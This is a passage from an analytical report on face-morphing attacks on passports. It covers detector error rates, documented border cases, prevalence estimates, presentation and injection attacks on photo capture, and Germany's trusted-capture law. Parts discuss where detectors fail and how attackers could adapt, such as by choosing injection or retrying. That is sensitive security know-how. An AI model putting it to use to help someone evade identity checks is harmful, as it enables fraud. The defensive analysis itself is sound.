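The company secunet advertises higher detection rates from the NIST test. It says its software caught 82 percent of handmade high-quality morphs with about 1 percent false alarms, and 94 percent with about 4 percent. The gap could come from a different set of morphs or a different version of the software. Ngan's 72 percent is the safer number for planning, because a company has an incentive to advertise its best category.

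### How many alerts would be real

A detector that catches 72 percent of morphs with a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms at an airport where few travelers carry morphs. Suppose one million travelers pass through the gates and 100 of them carry morphs. The detector would catch 72 of those and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,900 travelers, or 9,999 people. About one in 140 of the 10,071 alerts would be real.

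If p is the share of travelers who carry morphs, the share of alerts that are real is

p × (1 − MACER) / [p × (1 − MACER) + (1 − p) × BSCER]

The result depends heavily on p:

| Morphs per million travelers | Morphs caught | Honest travelers flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 7 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,390 |
| 100 | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 9,990 | 1 in 15 |
| 10,000 | 7,200 | 9,900 | 2 in 5 |

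For half the alerts to be real, about one traveler in 73 would have to carry a passport with a morphed photo. Nobody knows the true rate, which Ngan and Grother say is hard to estimate without technical means of detection. They say the cases found so far were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work.

The detector still has value despite these numbers. If officers picked 10,071 travelers at random, they could expect to find one morph, whereas the same number of alerts contains 72. An alert therefore justifies checking a traveler more closely, but it is far too weak a basis for accusing anyone.

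A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more morphs. At NIST's newer setting of 0.3 percent, false alarms would fall to about 3,000. If the detector still caught half the morphs (an invented figure), one alert in 61 would be real, but 50 criminals would get through instead of 28.

At an airport with 20,000 travelers a day, a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag 200 honest travelers daily. The Entry/Exit System allows face recognition to wrongly reject the same number, so the detector could roughly double the officers' work.

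### Running the detector in the background

Ngan proposes running detectors "behind the scenes", which would move this work away from the gate and let investigators review the alerts in order of suspicion.

A background pilot would quickly give an agency a good estimate of its own false alarm rate (BSCER), even if the agency didn't know which photos were morphs. If morphs are rare, nearly every alert is false, so the share of travelers flagged is almost the same as the BSCER.

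Finding out how common morphs are would be much harder. In the example, the detector raises 10,071 alerts if 100 travelers have morphed photos and about 10,000 if none do. Chance could easily move the total by 100 or more, so counting alerts can't show whether there are any morphs. Someone has to investigate the cases, and proving that a photo is a morph may require identifying the second person in it.

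Even then, the estimate depends on the laboratory miss rate. If investigators confirmed 72 morphs, the total would be 100 if the detector caught 72 percent, but 200 if it caught only 36 percent of the morphs that criminals actually use. A pilot alone can't measure the real miss rate, because morphs the detector misses produce no alert to investigate. Investigators could check a random sample of unflagged travelers, but with 28 missed morphs among nearly 990,000 people, the sample would have to be enormous. It would be better for the agency to run the detector on morphed passports that officers discovered by other means and see how many it flags.

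### What a hidden test cannot cover

NIST can test detectors only on morphs that already exist, and it adds new methods as they appear, so its test data lag behind the attacks. A sequestered method is new to the developers but may still resemble methods they know. A good score is therefore decent evidence that a detector can catch unfamiliar morphs of the general kinds that exist today, but much weaker evidence that it can catch morphs made with the methods that come after diffusion.

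Photos also differ between countries in size, lighting, cameras and the people they show. In NIST's 2020 tables, a threshold that works on one collection can work badly on another. At the threshold its developers had chosen, one Darmstadt detector flagged 71 percent of bona fide mugshots and almost none of the visa photos. Another flagged 18 percent of the mugshots and 56 percent of the visa photos. For some detectors, a threshold suited to large images produced more false alarms on small ones. An agency that copies a threshold from a benchmark could get a very different false alarm rate from the published one.

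BOEP's breakdowns suggest the same. In the University of Bologna's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0*, a differential detector had an EER of 4.83 percent on printed and scanned photos. The EER was 1.65 percent for images from the Norwegian site, 3.02 percent for Darmstadt and 8.77 percent for Twente, in the Netherlands. It also rose with age, from 2.68 percent for people aged 18 to 35 to 8.24 percent for those aged 56 to 75.

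The age figures support only tentative conclusions, because just 16 of the 150 people were in the oldest group. Part of the apparent effect of age may also be due to the site, since every photo that the software failed to process came from Twente, including some photos of people in the oldest group. The collection has only nine East Asian and nine Middle Eastern people, too few to show how the detector would do on passports from either region. None of the published breakdowns covers the number of years between the passport photo and the live one, which is the main worry with differential detectors.

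The biggest difference between a benchmark and a border is that attackers at a border can adapt to the detector. The morphs in a benchmark stay the same whatever software NIST or BOEP runs on them. A criminal who learned which photos a detector tends to miss would submit one of those, and the 72 percent average would no longer apply. A benchmark could measure this only if someone tried to defeat each detector individually, instead of running them all on the same hidden photos. Keeping applicants from accessing the detector or its scores makes its weaknesses harder to learn. A background pilot helps because travelers never find out whether their passports raised an alert.

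## Cases found at borders and in passport offices

Few real morphing attacks are publicly documented. Police rarely publish their files, so most accounts come from conference slides, trade news and company white papers, and several repeat one another. In some cases, a state issued a genuine passport with a morph in it. In others, somebody altered a passport after it was issued or sent a morphed photo to a visa office.

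### A forgery and a protest

The earliest known case was a forgery rather than an attack on enrollment. In 2013 a traveler showed the German Federal Police a British e-passport that had a morph laminated over the original photo, according to *Facial Morphing*, a 2019 white paper from the identity technology company Idemia. The morph blended the traveler's face with the rightful holder's.

A film over the data page doesn't change the chip, which presumably still contained the holder's own photo. The morph could fool an officer who looked only at the page. A gate would have compared the traveler with the chip photo, and an officer who compared the two photos could have seen that they differed. The case is a year older than *The Magic Passport*, so someone used a blended face in a passport before researchers showed that the enrollment attack was feasible.

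Idemia describes the case in three sentences of its introduction and cites no police source. It also says that at least four European countries had reported genuine passports issued with morphs. All were found by chance, and Idemia says they were very likely a tiny part of "an enormous problem." The company sells the photo capture systems that the paper recommends, so it has a commercial reason to think the problem enormous. The chance discoveries suggest that other morphs went unnoticed, but they can't show how many.

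The second case was a protest in September 2018, when a member of the German activist collective Peng! successfully applied for a German passport with a photo that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. NIST lists this among "Real Cases of Morphing" in its slides and cites a report in *Der Spiegel*. It was a true enrollment attack because a passport office accepted the morph. But it tested only the first half of the scheme, since nobody suggests that Mogherini tried to travel on the passport. The case came to light because the activists, unlike criminals, wanted publicity.

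### The Slovenian passports

The best-documented criminal cases involve genuine Slovenian passports. Matjaž Torkar, deputy commander of the airport police station at Brnik, near Ljubljana, described them at a NIST conference in November 2022. The first came to light in 2020, when officers caught several passengers from the same flight, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). The passengers had already passed through automated gates, and an alert Polish border guard caught one of them.

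The travelers were seeking refugee status, unlike the wanted criminals described in the research literature. An organized group had paired them with Slovenian citizens who resembled them. Laboratory tests that pair similar-looking people are therefore closer to this practice than tests that pair people at random.

Torkar also answered written questions from the audience, in a log published by NIST (2022). He wrote that all the cases were confirmed morphs and that the police had identified both the users and the owners of the passports. The police obtained two of the passports and compared the fingerprints on the chips with those of the real owner. The prints matched, which helped the police prosecute the owner, a Slovenian citizen.

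The fingerprints are much better evidence than an expert's opinion that a picture looks blended, because they tied the application to one person while somebody else was using the passport. A fingerprint check could also have stopped the traveler at the border. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing fingerprints or irises where the passport contains them, because authorities often collect these in person and an applicant has less chance to manipulate them. Torkar's answer is the closest thing to a court record in the published accounts of morphing.

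The number of cases is less clear. Busch says in his 2022 slides that Slovenian police reported more than 40 in September 2021, all found by the airport police in Ljubljana within 12 months. NIST's slides cite Torkar's talk of November 2022 for "over 40" cases detected in Slovenia since 2020. Both could be true if the police found few new cases in the 14 months between the talks, or Torkar may have repeated the earlier total.

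Slovenian Police's *Annual report on the work of the Police for 2025* (2026) counts 134 forged or altered documents found at border crossing points that year, most with false or altered stamps, but gives no separate figure for morphs. A passport issued with a morph might not belong in this category anyway, since nobody forged or altered it after issue.

### Suspected morphs in Australian visa applications

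Australia's Department of Home Affairs has seen possible morphs in visa applications. Applicants for one type of visa take a live photo with an app on their own phones. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, a 2025 presentation from the department, Prince described submissions in which the traveler's face appeared to be merged with a picture of someone else.

In these cases the suspect image was the supposed live photo, and the passport photo may have been genuine. Prince suspects that travel or immigration agents who profit from handling applications were responsible for most breaches of the live photo rule. Some of the travelers may therefore have been applying under their own names, with a blended picture used to get around a photo check rather than to let two people share an identity.

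Prince sees clear signs of morphing software but writes that "lacking ground truth we cannot be certain", meaning that nobody had the original pictures or a confession to confirm it. He does not say how many cases there were. The presentation is good evidence that a government received manipulated images, weaker evidence that they were morphs, and no evidence of morphs in Australian passports.

### Similar frauds without a morph

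Criminals can also obtain genuine passports by fraud without morphing a photo. *International Killers Armed with Bosnian Passports*, from Bosnia's Centre for Investigative Reporting (CIN), reports that authorities in several Bosnian cities issued documents between 2013 and 2022 that combined citizens' stolen personal data with the criminals' own photographs. In the usual morphing attack, by contrast, the applicant's name is real and only the photo is false. Transparency International's *North Macedonia the double affair* reports that interior ministry employees in North Macedonia issued false passports to organized crime figures, and that several officials were convicted.

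Each of the Bosnian photos showed only one person, so even a perfect morph detector would not have flagged them. But both the Bosnian and Slovenian passports fit the label "fraudulently obtained genuine", so an agency that counts cases under that label will group both kinds together.

In August 2026, Spain's national police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates in their names, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). The police accuse him of using altered photographs and face-changing software during video identity checks. He was caught when the software briefly failed and showed his real face. The target was a private company and the report mentions no morph, but a broad count of "face manipulation" cases could include all 38 attempts.

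### What official statistics leave out

Members of the German parliament asked their government how many morphing cases it knew of since 2020 in identity documents issued by German authorities. The government replied in June 2026 that it had no such data (Bundestag, *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System*, 2026). Police statistics include suspected photo manipulation in genuine documents under document forgery, a category that also covers many other offenses and had 87,969 cases in 2025.

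Germany has required securely transmitted digital photos since May 2025, partly to prevent morphing, but these statistics can't show whether the rule worked. The total fell by more than 21,000 between 2022 and 2023, then rose by 317 between 2024 and 2025. Even if the rule had prevented several hundred morphing cases, that effect couldn't be distinguished from changes in the number of ordinary forgeries.

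A report of no known morphing cases means little if the authorities cannot search their records for morphing. In Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's *Mit „Morphing“ und auf andere Weise ge- und verfälschte Personaldokumente* (2020), the government of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt said that its police and registration offices knew of no attempted or completed morphing, but that neither recorded morphing in a searchable form. A search of police files from 2014 to 2019 on forged or altered German identity documents found 11 investigations that might be relevant, though the government warned that the results were of very limited validity.

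### Over 1,000 cases or a few dozen

Border inspectors around Europe have discovered over 1,000 passports with morphed photos, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, which draws on an interview with Busch. Agencies surveyed by the European research project iMARS reported far fewer cases. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reported in April 2024 that the survey covered 20 agencies, including passport offices, border authorities and federal police, from 19 countries. About half had never discovered a morphing attack, and the others had found between one and five each. Most of the discoveries were made by people rather than software.

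If ten agencies had found one to five cases each, the survey's total would be between 10 and 50. Busch's figure is at least 20 times as large.

The survey must have missed or excluded many cases, because Slovenia's airport police alone had reported more than 40 and no agency in the survey reported more than five. Perhaps nobody answered for the airport police, or a Slovenian passport office answered and counted only morphs found in applications. The questionnaire was still open, and with roughly one agency per country it could not cover every office that might have found a morph. But adding 40 Slovenian cases to the survey brings the total to 90 at most. Reaching 1,000 would take about 25 groups of cases the size of Slovenia's, and the public record describes only one group that large.

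Double counting could account for some of the difference. If a Polish guard stops a traveler with a Slovenian passport, both countries may record the case. When Busch questioned Torkar at the 2022 conference, he assumed that officers in Poland had helped reveal the Slovenian cases. But this would only double the count. Each case would have to be counted 20 times to turn 50 into 1,000, which is hard to believe unless somebody counted every border crossing as a separate case.

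Different definitions could explain more of the gap. Some agencies in the iMARS survey had each recorded over a hundred cases of other kinds of image manipulation, and ten such agencies would together exceed 1,000. The two counts might be compatible if Busch's figure included retouched portraits or overlays like the one from 2013, but there is no evidence that it did. Science Norway refers specifically to passports with morphed photos, though it gives no method, period or breakdown by country.

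The wording also differs between publications. *Facial morphing*, by Regula, a company that sells document-checking equipment, cites a presentation by Busch for over 1,000 "reported cases of face morphing attacks." That phrase could include applications that a passport office rejected, whereas Science Norway refers to passports found by border inspectors. Both publications appear to depend on Busch, so they don't confirm each other.

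He works with police in Norway and elsewhere in Europe, so he may well know of cases that agencies have never published. That would explain the gap without any error on either side, but outsiders can't check it. His later slides, Busch (2026), in *EINSTEIN Project*, don't update the count. The figure of over 1,000 is an expert's claim, and how he reached it is unpublished. The survey is a small and incomplete tally. The Slovenian series has the firmest support, because a police officer involved said that every case had been confirmed.

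### From cases found to cases that exist

The prevalence of morphs, meaning their share among all passports or all travelers, remains unknown, and neither count measures it. Ngan and Grother attribute the known cases to ordinary border and immigration work, citing Prince, Torkar and the *Spiegel* article on Peng! as examples. That description fits the Slovenian cases but hardly fits the Peng! publicity stunt. None of the three examples came from a systematic search of a representative group of passports.

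If the authorities have found D morphs and their checks catch a share q of all morphs in existence, the total is about D / q. The table applies this formula, using invented detection rates, to the highest count consistent with the iMARS survey and to Busch's figure.

| Share of morphs found | Total if the authorities found 50 | Total if they found 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 500 | 10,000 |
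| 1% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

The unknown detection rate matters more than the dispute over the counts. Finding 50 morphs at a detection rate of 0.1 percent would imply five times as many morphs in total as finding 1,000 at a rate of 10 percent.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In tests by Godage and colleagues, specialists caught about 61 percent of digital morphs, but they knew to look for them. An officer at a busy counter usually isn't looking for morphs, and automated gates let the passengers through in 2020.

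An agency's report that it has found no morphs is also weak evidence that there were none. If 100 people with morphed passports go through an agency's checks and each has a 1 percent chance of being caught, the probability that the agency catches nobody is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 300 such people, it is about 5 percent. The agencies in the survey that had found no morphs may have had anywhere from none to hundreds.

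These calculations treat discoveries as independent, but real discoveries aren't. Once investigators had one passport from the Slovenian group, they could look for others like it, so more than 40 cases may stem from a few lucky discoveries. If the Polish guard had been less alert that day, the public record might contain far fewer cases, even though just as many people would have been traveling on morphed passports.

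Frequent use also makes a passport more likely to turn up. With a chance of discovery d at each crossing, the chance of discovery after n crossings is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If each use of a morphed passport carries a 1 percent chance of discovery, a passport used 50 times has about a 40 percent chance of being discovered. Known cases will then overrepresent people who travel often. Someone who uses a morphed passport for a single journey to seek asylum will probably never appear in the figures.

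A proper estimate would need a random sample of travelers and a check that doesn't depend on noticing something odd about the photo. Fingerprints could provide that check where the passport contains them, as they did in Slovenia. If one traveler in 10,000 were using somebody else's morphed passport, a random sample of 30,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Investigators would still have to separate morphs from ordinary lookalike fraud, which also produces a fingerprint mismatch. They would also miss accomplices traveling on their own morphed passports, because their fingerprints would match.

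Australia's visa app already has one element of such a study. Prince says staff check samples of applications on both sides of the software's threshold that would not normally get a review, but his slides give no rates. Busch's 2026 slides mention field tests of image checks with the UK Home Office and an application to introduce morph detection in the Norwegian police.

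## Attacks on the camera at enrollment and at the gate

The suspected morphs that Prince describes reached Australia's visa authorities through an app that takes live photos. A live photo is only as trustworthy as the camera and phone used to take it. An attacker can hold something false up to the lens (a presentation attack) or feed false images into the data stream behind it (an injection attack).

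### Once at enrollment, or at every crossing

At a border gate, an attacker carrying somebody else's passport has to present a convincing likeness of the person in its photo at every crossing. At a first enrollment, there is no earlier passport photo to match, and whatever the camera accepts becomes the reference. If it accepts a morph, both contributors can later show their own faces at a gate, and a presentation attack detector there will not flag them because their faces are real.

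Suppose the detectors at enrollment and at the gate each miss 20 percent of attacks. An attack on enrollment has a one in five chance and has to work only once, while a masked traveler has to get past the detector on every trip. If the attempts are independent, the traveler's chance of crossing ten times is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. They probably aren't independent, since a mask that gets past a gate once may well do so again, which would make the difference between the two chances smaller.

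Better detection at a gate also protects every later crossing, but when a passport office improves its detection, the photos it has already accepted stay in use until the passports expire.

A morphed passport can also undermine remote identity checks. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets rules for companies that perform these checks. A company that relies on a passport chip must verify the issuer's signature and extract the chip's photo to compare it with the applicant. A criminal with a morphed passport could pass both checks without a mask or a false video, and obtain a digital certificate in the accomplice's name.

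### What detectors look for

A print or a screen is flat, but on a real face the nose is closer to the camera than the ears. A time-of-flight sensor can measure that depth directly by timing how long light takes to bounce back. Paper, glass and silicone also reflect light differently from skin, and near-infrared light can bring out the difference. Video adds motion as a cue, because a living face is never quite still and its parts appear to shift relative to one another as the head turns.

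Active systems tell the person to blink or turn their head, or they flash colored light and look for its reflection. Passive systems analyze a photo or video without asking the person to do anything.

These cues are less useful against injection, because a recording of a real face can contain most of them. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, divides the defenses into two groups. The first protects the channel by having the app check for tampering with the camera or software and for oddities in the session's technical data. The second examines the pictures for signs of replay or computer generation, and adds procedural controls such as unpredictable requests or a human operator.

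At a gate, the authority owns the camera and the equipment behind it, so an intruder would first need access to them. With remote enrollment, the applicant owns the phone. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) warn that nobody can guarantee the integrity of the camera in some phones.

### How ISO/IEC 30107 counts errors

The ISO/IEC 30107 standards define a presentation attack as showing the capture device an object or a human feature in a way meant to "interfere with system policy." The attacker usually wants to pass as another person (impersonation) or to avoid being recognized as themselves (evasion). Enrolling a second time under a new name counts as evasion. An applicant who holds up a morph doesn't fit neatly into either category, because they want to look like themselves and somebody else at once.

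The standards use two error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest presentations that it wrongly flags.

Older studies of morph detection borrowed both abbreviations, but in presentation attack testing they are still the current terms.

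As with morph detectors, a stricter threshold lowers the rate of missed attacks (APCER) but raises the rate of false alarms (BPCER). NIST reports the APCER at a BPCER of 1 percent, which suits border gates, where attacks are rare and false alarms hold up the line. It also reports the BPCER at an APCER of 1 percent, which suits services such as online banking, where a missed attack is expensive. Passport enrollment seems closer to online banking, because a missed attack can result in a passport that is valid for ten years, while an honest applicant who sets off an alarm can usually try again or visit an office.

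An APCER means little without the type of attack it measures. A hypothetical detector that catches all of 900 printed photos but none of 100 masks has an overall APCER of 10 percent, even though it misses every mask.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

In early 2023, NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine kinds and 21,000 bona fide presentations. Most of the test inputs were still photos. All the attack types were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST kept the test images hidden.

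The best algorithms detected the familiar attacks very well. At a BPCER of 1 percent, at least one algorithm missed no flexible silicone masks in the impersonation test, and four missed no prints or screens in the standard version of that test. On two other kinds of attack, even the best algorithm missed 7 percent and 13 percent, respectively. Ngan and colleagues named only the kinds that several developers could already detect and withheld the rest, so attackers can't learn from the published results which other kinds to try.

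The same pictures could also be easy or hard to detect as attacks, depending on the task. One unnamed kind of attack appeared in both the impersonation and evasion tests, with the same number of photos in each. The best impersonation detector missed 13 percent of these attacks, while the best evasion detector missed 62 percent. Only 27 of the 82 algorithms attempted the evasion test, which may account for part of the gap.

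Ngan said that some developers' algorithms caught two or three kinds of attack but "none caught them all," according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. Combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. Video often helped too.

These results are more than three years old and do not cover active systems, special sensors, or injection attacks. NIST planned to restart the evaluation with new data in the second half of 2025 (Grother, 2025, *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*).

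### Tests with real users

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run tests that more closely resemble remote enrollment. In its 2024 demonstration, 660 people used 21 systems, and testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2 percent of attacks that used prints and screens, but the worst missed 88 percent.

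Active systems rejected honest users more often. The median system accepted them 85 percent of the time, and the error rate was 9 percent for people aged 18 to 45 but 20 percent for those over 45. That is a serious drawback for a passport office, which has to serve applicants of every age.

DHS followed this in 2025 with a "rally" that set thresholds for each measure. The active test covered the whole capture process with real users, while the passive test ran software on samples DHS had already collected.

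| Type of system | Systems tested | Met the BPCER threshold | Met the APCER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only two of the 18 systems met every threshold. Paravision's passive system missed 1.7 percent of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of honest users. Idemia's active system missed 3.3 percent of attacks, flagged 4.8 percent of honest users and took 23 seconds on average.

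Vendors have publicized their better numbers. A company press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), says that its system was the only one of the 18 to let no attack through. The same system wrongly flagged 6 percent of honest users, exceeding the 5 percent threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*.

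Lighting and guidance matter as much as the choice of product. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had configured to flag 1 percent of honest users.

| Conditions | Systems with a BPCER below 3% on all three phones | Predicted BPCER of a typical system |
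|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office brightness, with an app taking the photo automatically | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Of a million honest applicants, the typical system would flag 14,000 under the best conditions and 54,000 in low light. One system made no errors in office light, but in low light it flagged 66 percent of users on one phone and 4 percent on another. Results from a well-lit laboratory are therefore a poor guide to how these systems perform when people take selfies at home.

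Howard and colleagues measured only false alarms, so their results don't show whether the systems also missed more attacks in poor light. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI (2023), point out that in remote checks the attacker controls factors such as lighting and camera quality, which may help hide an attack. They therefore want enforced minimum requirements.

### What a laboratory pass proves

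Many buyers rely instead on pass letters from commercial laboratories. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that public listings from iBeta, a well-known laboratory, confirm only that a product met the limits. The limit for missed attacks is strict (0 percent), but the limit for false alarms is often loose (15 percent). Paravision did well in the DHS rally and has an interest in the comparison, but its point about false alarms is fair, because a detector that wrongly flagged 15 percent of applicants would be a nuisance at any passport office.

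Injection attacks have their own test specification, CEN/TS 18099, which European standards bodies published in November 2024. A laboratory looks for an attack that gets through, tries to reproduce it and rates how difficult it was. The three test levels (basic, substantial and high) differ in the number of attacks and the days of testing. Carta, who edited the specification, says no system is invulnerable, so a pass means that skilled people looked for a limited time and found no way in.

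Most published results are perfect scores. FaceTec (2025) lists a test by the laboratory BixeLab in which FaceTec's software rejected all 48 injection attacks. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, October 2026) reports another perfect score. Announcements like these don't show how many products failed.

A system that stops all 48 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of around 6 percent, even if every future attack resembles those in the test. A system that misses a share m of such attacks would stop 48 independent ones with probability (1 − m)^48, which is about 5 percent when m is 6 percent. The attacks in a test may also be variations on a few methods, in which case they provide less evidence than 48 independent attacks would.

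New kinds of attack are a bigger problem. If a share w of attacks is of a kind the laboratory didn't try, the overall miss rate is

(1 − w) × miss rate on tested kinds + w × miss rate on new kinds

The laboratory measures only the miss rate for known kinds of attack. Suppose that rate is zero and the system misses 60 percent of attacks of a new kind. If one attack in ten is of the new kind, the system misses 6 percent of all attacks. If attackers learn of the weakness and all switch to the new kind, it misses 60 percent, though its pass letter is still valid. More tests of the known kinds would make the measured rate more precise but would not put an upper bound on the miss rate for new kinds.

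In NIST's results, algorithms that were excellent on some kinds of attack did badly on others in the same year. Grother lists a possible addition to ISO/IEC 30107 that would specify which attacks a test must include. That would make passing results easier to compare, but it would also give developers a fixed set of attacks to design for.

Academic competitions can cover more variety. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) drew 137 teams. It simulated 14 physical and 40 digital kinds of attack for each person in its collection, producing 679,097 videos. A collection of videos can test software that examines pictures, but not whether an app would detect a fake camera feed on a phone.

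### What a phone app would have to control

A camera app could replace photo uploads by applicants only if it blocked both presentation attacks, in which someone holds a morph up to the lens, and injection attacks, in which someone substitutes one for the camera's output. A morph shows no real person, so it could enter only in these two ways. If the app blocked both, the passport office would receive a picture of one living person as the camera saw them.

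Stopping only presentation attacks or only injection attacks isn't enough, because the attacker chooses which to use. Suppose an app misses 1 percent of presentation attacks and 30 percent of injection attacks. A sensible attacker will use injection and succeed 30 percent of the time. Cutting the miss rate for presentation attacks to 0.1 percent would not lower that success rate.

The scope of CEN/TS 18099, published by Sweden's standards body, SIS (2026), excludes presentation attack testing, and ISO/IEC 30107 doesn't cover injection attacks. A product can be certified against one type of attack and have no defense against the other, so a buyer needs evidence on both.

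Retries need a limit as well. With a miss rate of 2 percent, an attacker allowed 50 attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. ETSI requires a limit on retries when applicants film an identity document, and the same reasoning applies to filming a face.

### The European testing deadline

Qualified trust service providers in Europe must complete biometric testing under ETSI's rules by the end of 2026, according to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. These providers are supervised companies that issue legally recognized electronic certificates. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of face matching.

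Two other dates are easy to confuse with this one. The same providers had until 21 May 2026 to align with the EU's revised law on electronic identity, Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reported. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's specification the reference standard for these identity checks from 19 August 2027. By then, an accredited laboratory or a national authority must also have tested the providers' remote checks of physical identity documents, including their protection against injected video. The tests must then be repeated every two years, which lets laboratories add new attacks each time but leaves up to two years between tests.

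Laboratories are still building capacity for injection testing. iBeta began offering the tests only in June 2026, and the international standard for them is due in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The European rules apply to trust service providers, so a passport office that wanted to enroll applicants by phone would have to demand comparable tests itself.

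## Trusted photo capture: laws, standards and procedures

A morph gets into a genuine passport because someone can alter or replace the photo before the state signs it. Trusted capture denies the applicant that opportunity by putting the photo under the issuing authority's control. The remaining risk depends on whom the authority trusts with the photo.

| Form of capture | Whom the authority must trust | Main remaining risk |
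|---|---|---|
| Paper print or uploaded file | The applicant | The applicant submits a morph |
| Photographer who sends the file directly | The photographer and the transfer service | A corrupt or careless photographer |
| Unattended booth | The booth's maker and operator | Something false in front of the lens |
| Camera at the counter, with an official watching | The official and the camera's supplier | A corrupt official, a convincing mask or a false claim of identity |

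The two middle rows could arguably go in either order. A photographer watches the applicant, who therefore can't hold a tablet up to the lens, but the photographer also handles the file and could be bribed. A booth removes the risk of bribery but leaves the applicant unwatched. Ngan and Grother list photographers under both attended and unattended capture. They count certified photographers at places such as town halls and post offices as attended enrollment if the staff are trained and vetted and send photos directly to the agency. They trust unattended capture less, and want booths to have hardware that prevents tampering and uploads, plus presentation attack detection of the kind tested under ISO/IEC 30107.

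Relying on photographers also means relying on many people. Germany's government counted 45,000 registered photo studios in 2020. A criminal needs only one that is willing to submit a morph for money. If one in 10,000 (an invented figure) were willing, Germany would have four or five such studios.

Taking the photo at the counter leaves the applicant no file to alter, but insiders can still issue false passports. The North Macedonian ministry employees who did so didn't need morphs. An unaltered photo can also be enrolled under a stolen name. Biometric Update's *Germany's eID cards issued without adequate identity verification* quotes Berlin police as saying that not all registration offices have devices for checking identity documents. The article concerns electronic identity cards, but a passport office without these devices could also photograph an impostor and fail to detect the stolen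 identity.

### Germany's choice

Before its reform, Germany regulated only how a passport photo looked. Fraunhofer IGD's *Passport photos at passport offices only* notes that people could photograph themselves against a white wall with a self-timer, and officials accepted the photos.

The interior ministry drafted a new law in December 2019, 15 months after the Peng! protest. It was on the cabinet's agenda for 3 June 2020, according to an internal government memo, *Vermerk für die St-Runde am Freitag, den 29. Mai 2020* (2020). The lower house passed it on 5 November and the upper house consented on 27 November, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen* (2020). The photo rules took effect on 1 May 2025. Since then, applicants may use only photos that the authority takes or that a photographer provides digitally,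 according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior.

The German government explained its reasons in its 2020 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen*. It argued that nobody could reliably detect morphs with the technology of the time, especially after printing and scanning. It described requiring every applicant to have the photo taken at the office as the most secure option, but rejected this because of the economic consequences for photo shops. It also decided against leaving photo capture entirely to private businesses. If an official suspects manipulation, the office can take a new photo on the spot, usually without a second appointment.

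The photographer's route works like this, under the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (2025), a draft ordinance whose photo rules the ministry kept when it resubmitted the text in January 2026:

1. The photographer registers with a cloud service, proving their trade and their identity. The proof of identity has to meet the highest European security level.
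2. Before every upload, the photographer proves their identity again.
3. The service permanently links the photo to a pseudonym for that person. The photo is encrypted, and the service cannot open it.
4. The applicant takes a code to the passport office, which uses it to download the photo.
5. The office enters the pseudonym in the passport register as the source of the photo.

This procedure establishes who sent the photo, but not that it shows only one person. The chip's signature has the same limitation. The ordinance requires certification for the upload software but not for an ordinary studio's camera. It also requires checks of photographers' identity and trade, but not the vetting that Ngan and Grother recommend.

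It does make corruption riskier. The cloud service has to keep its transfer logs for ten and a half years, long enough to cover the life of a ten-year passport. If an office has specific reasons to believe that somebody made a photo improperly, it can demand the name behind the pseudonym. Investigators who found one morph could then look for others from the same photographer.

A German consulate may still accept a paper photo if it can't take an electronic one, but it must record the source in the register as "not verifiable". Investigators can later use this label to decide which photos to check first, but it doesn't make the photo any safer.

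### Late terminals and disputed fees

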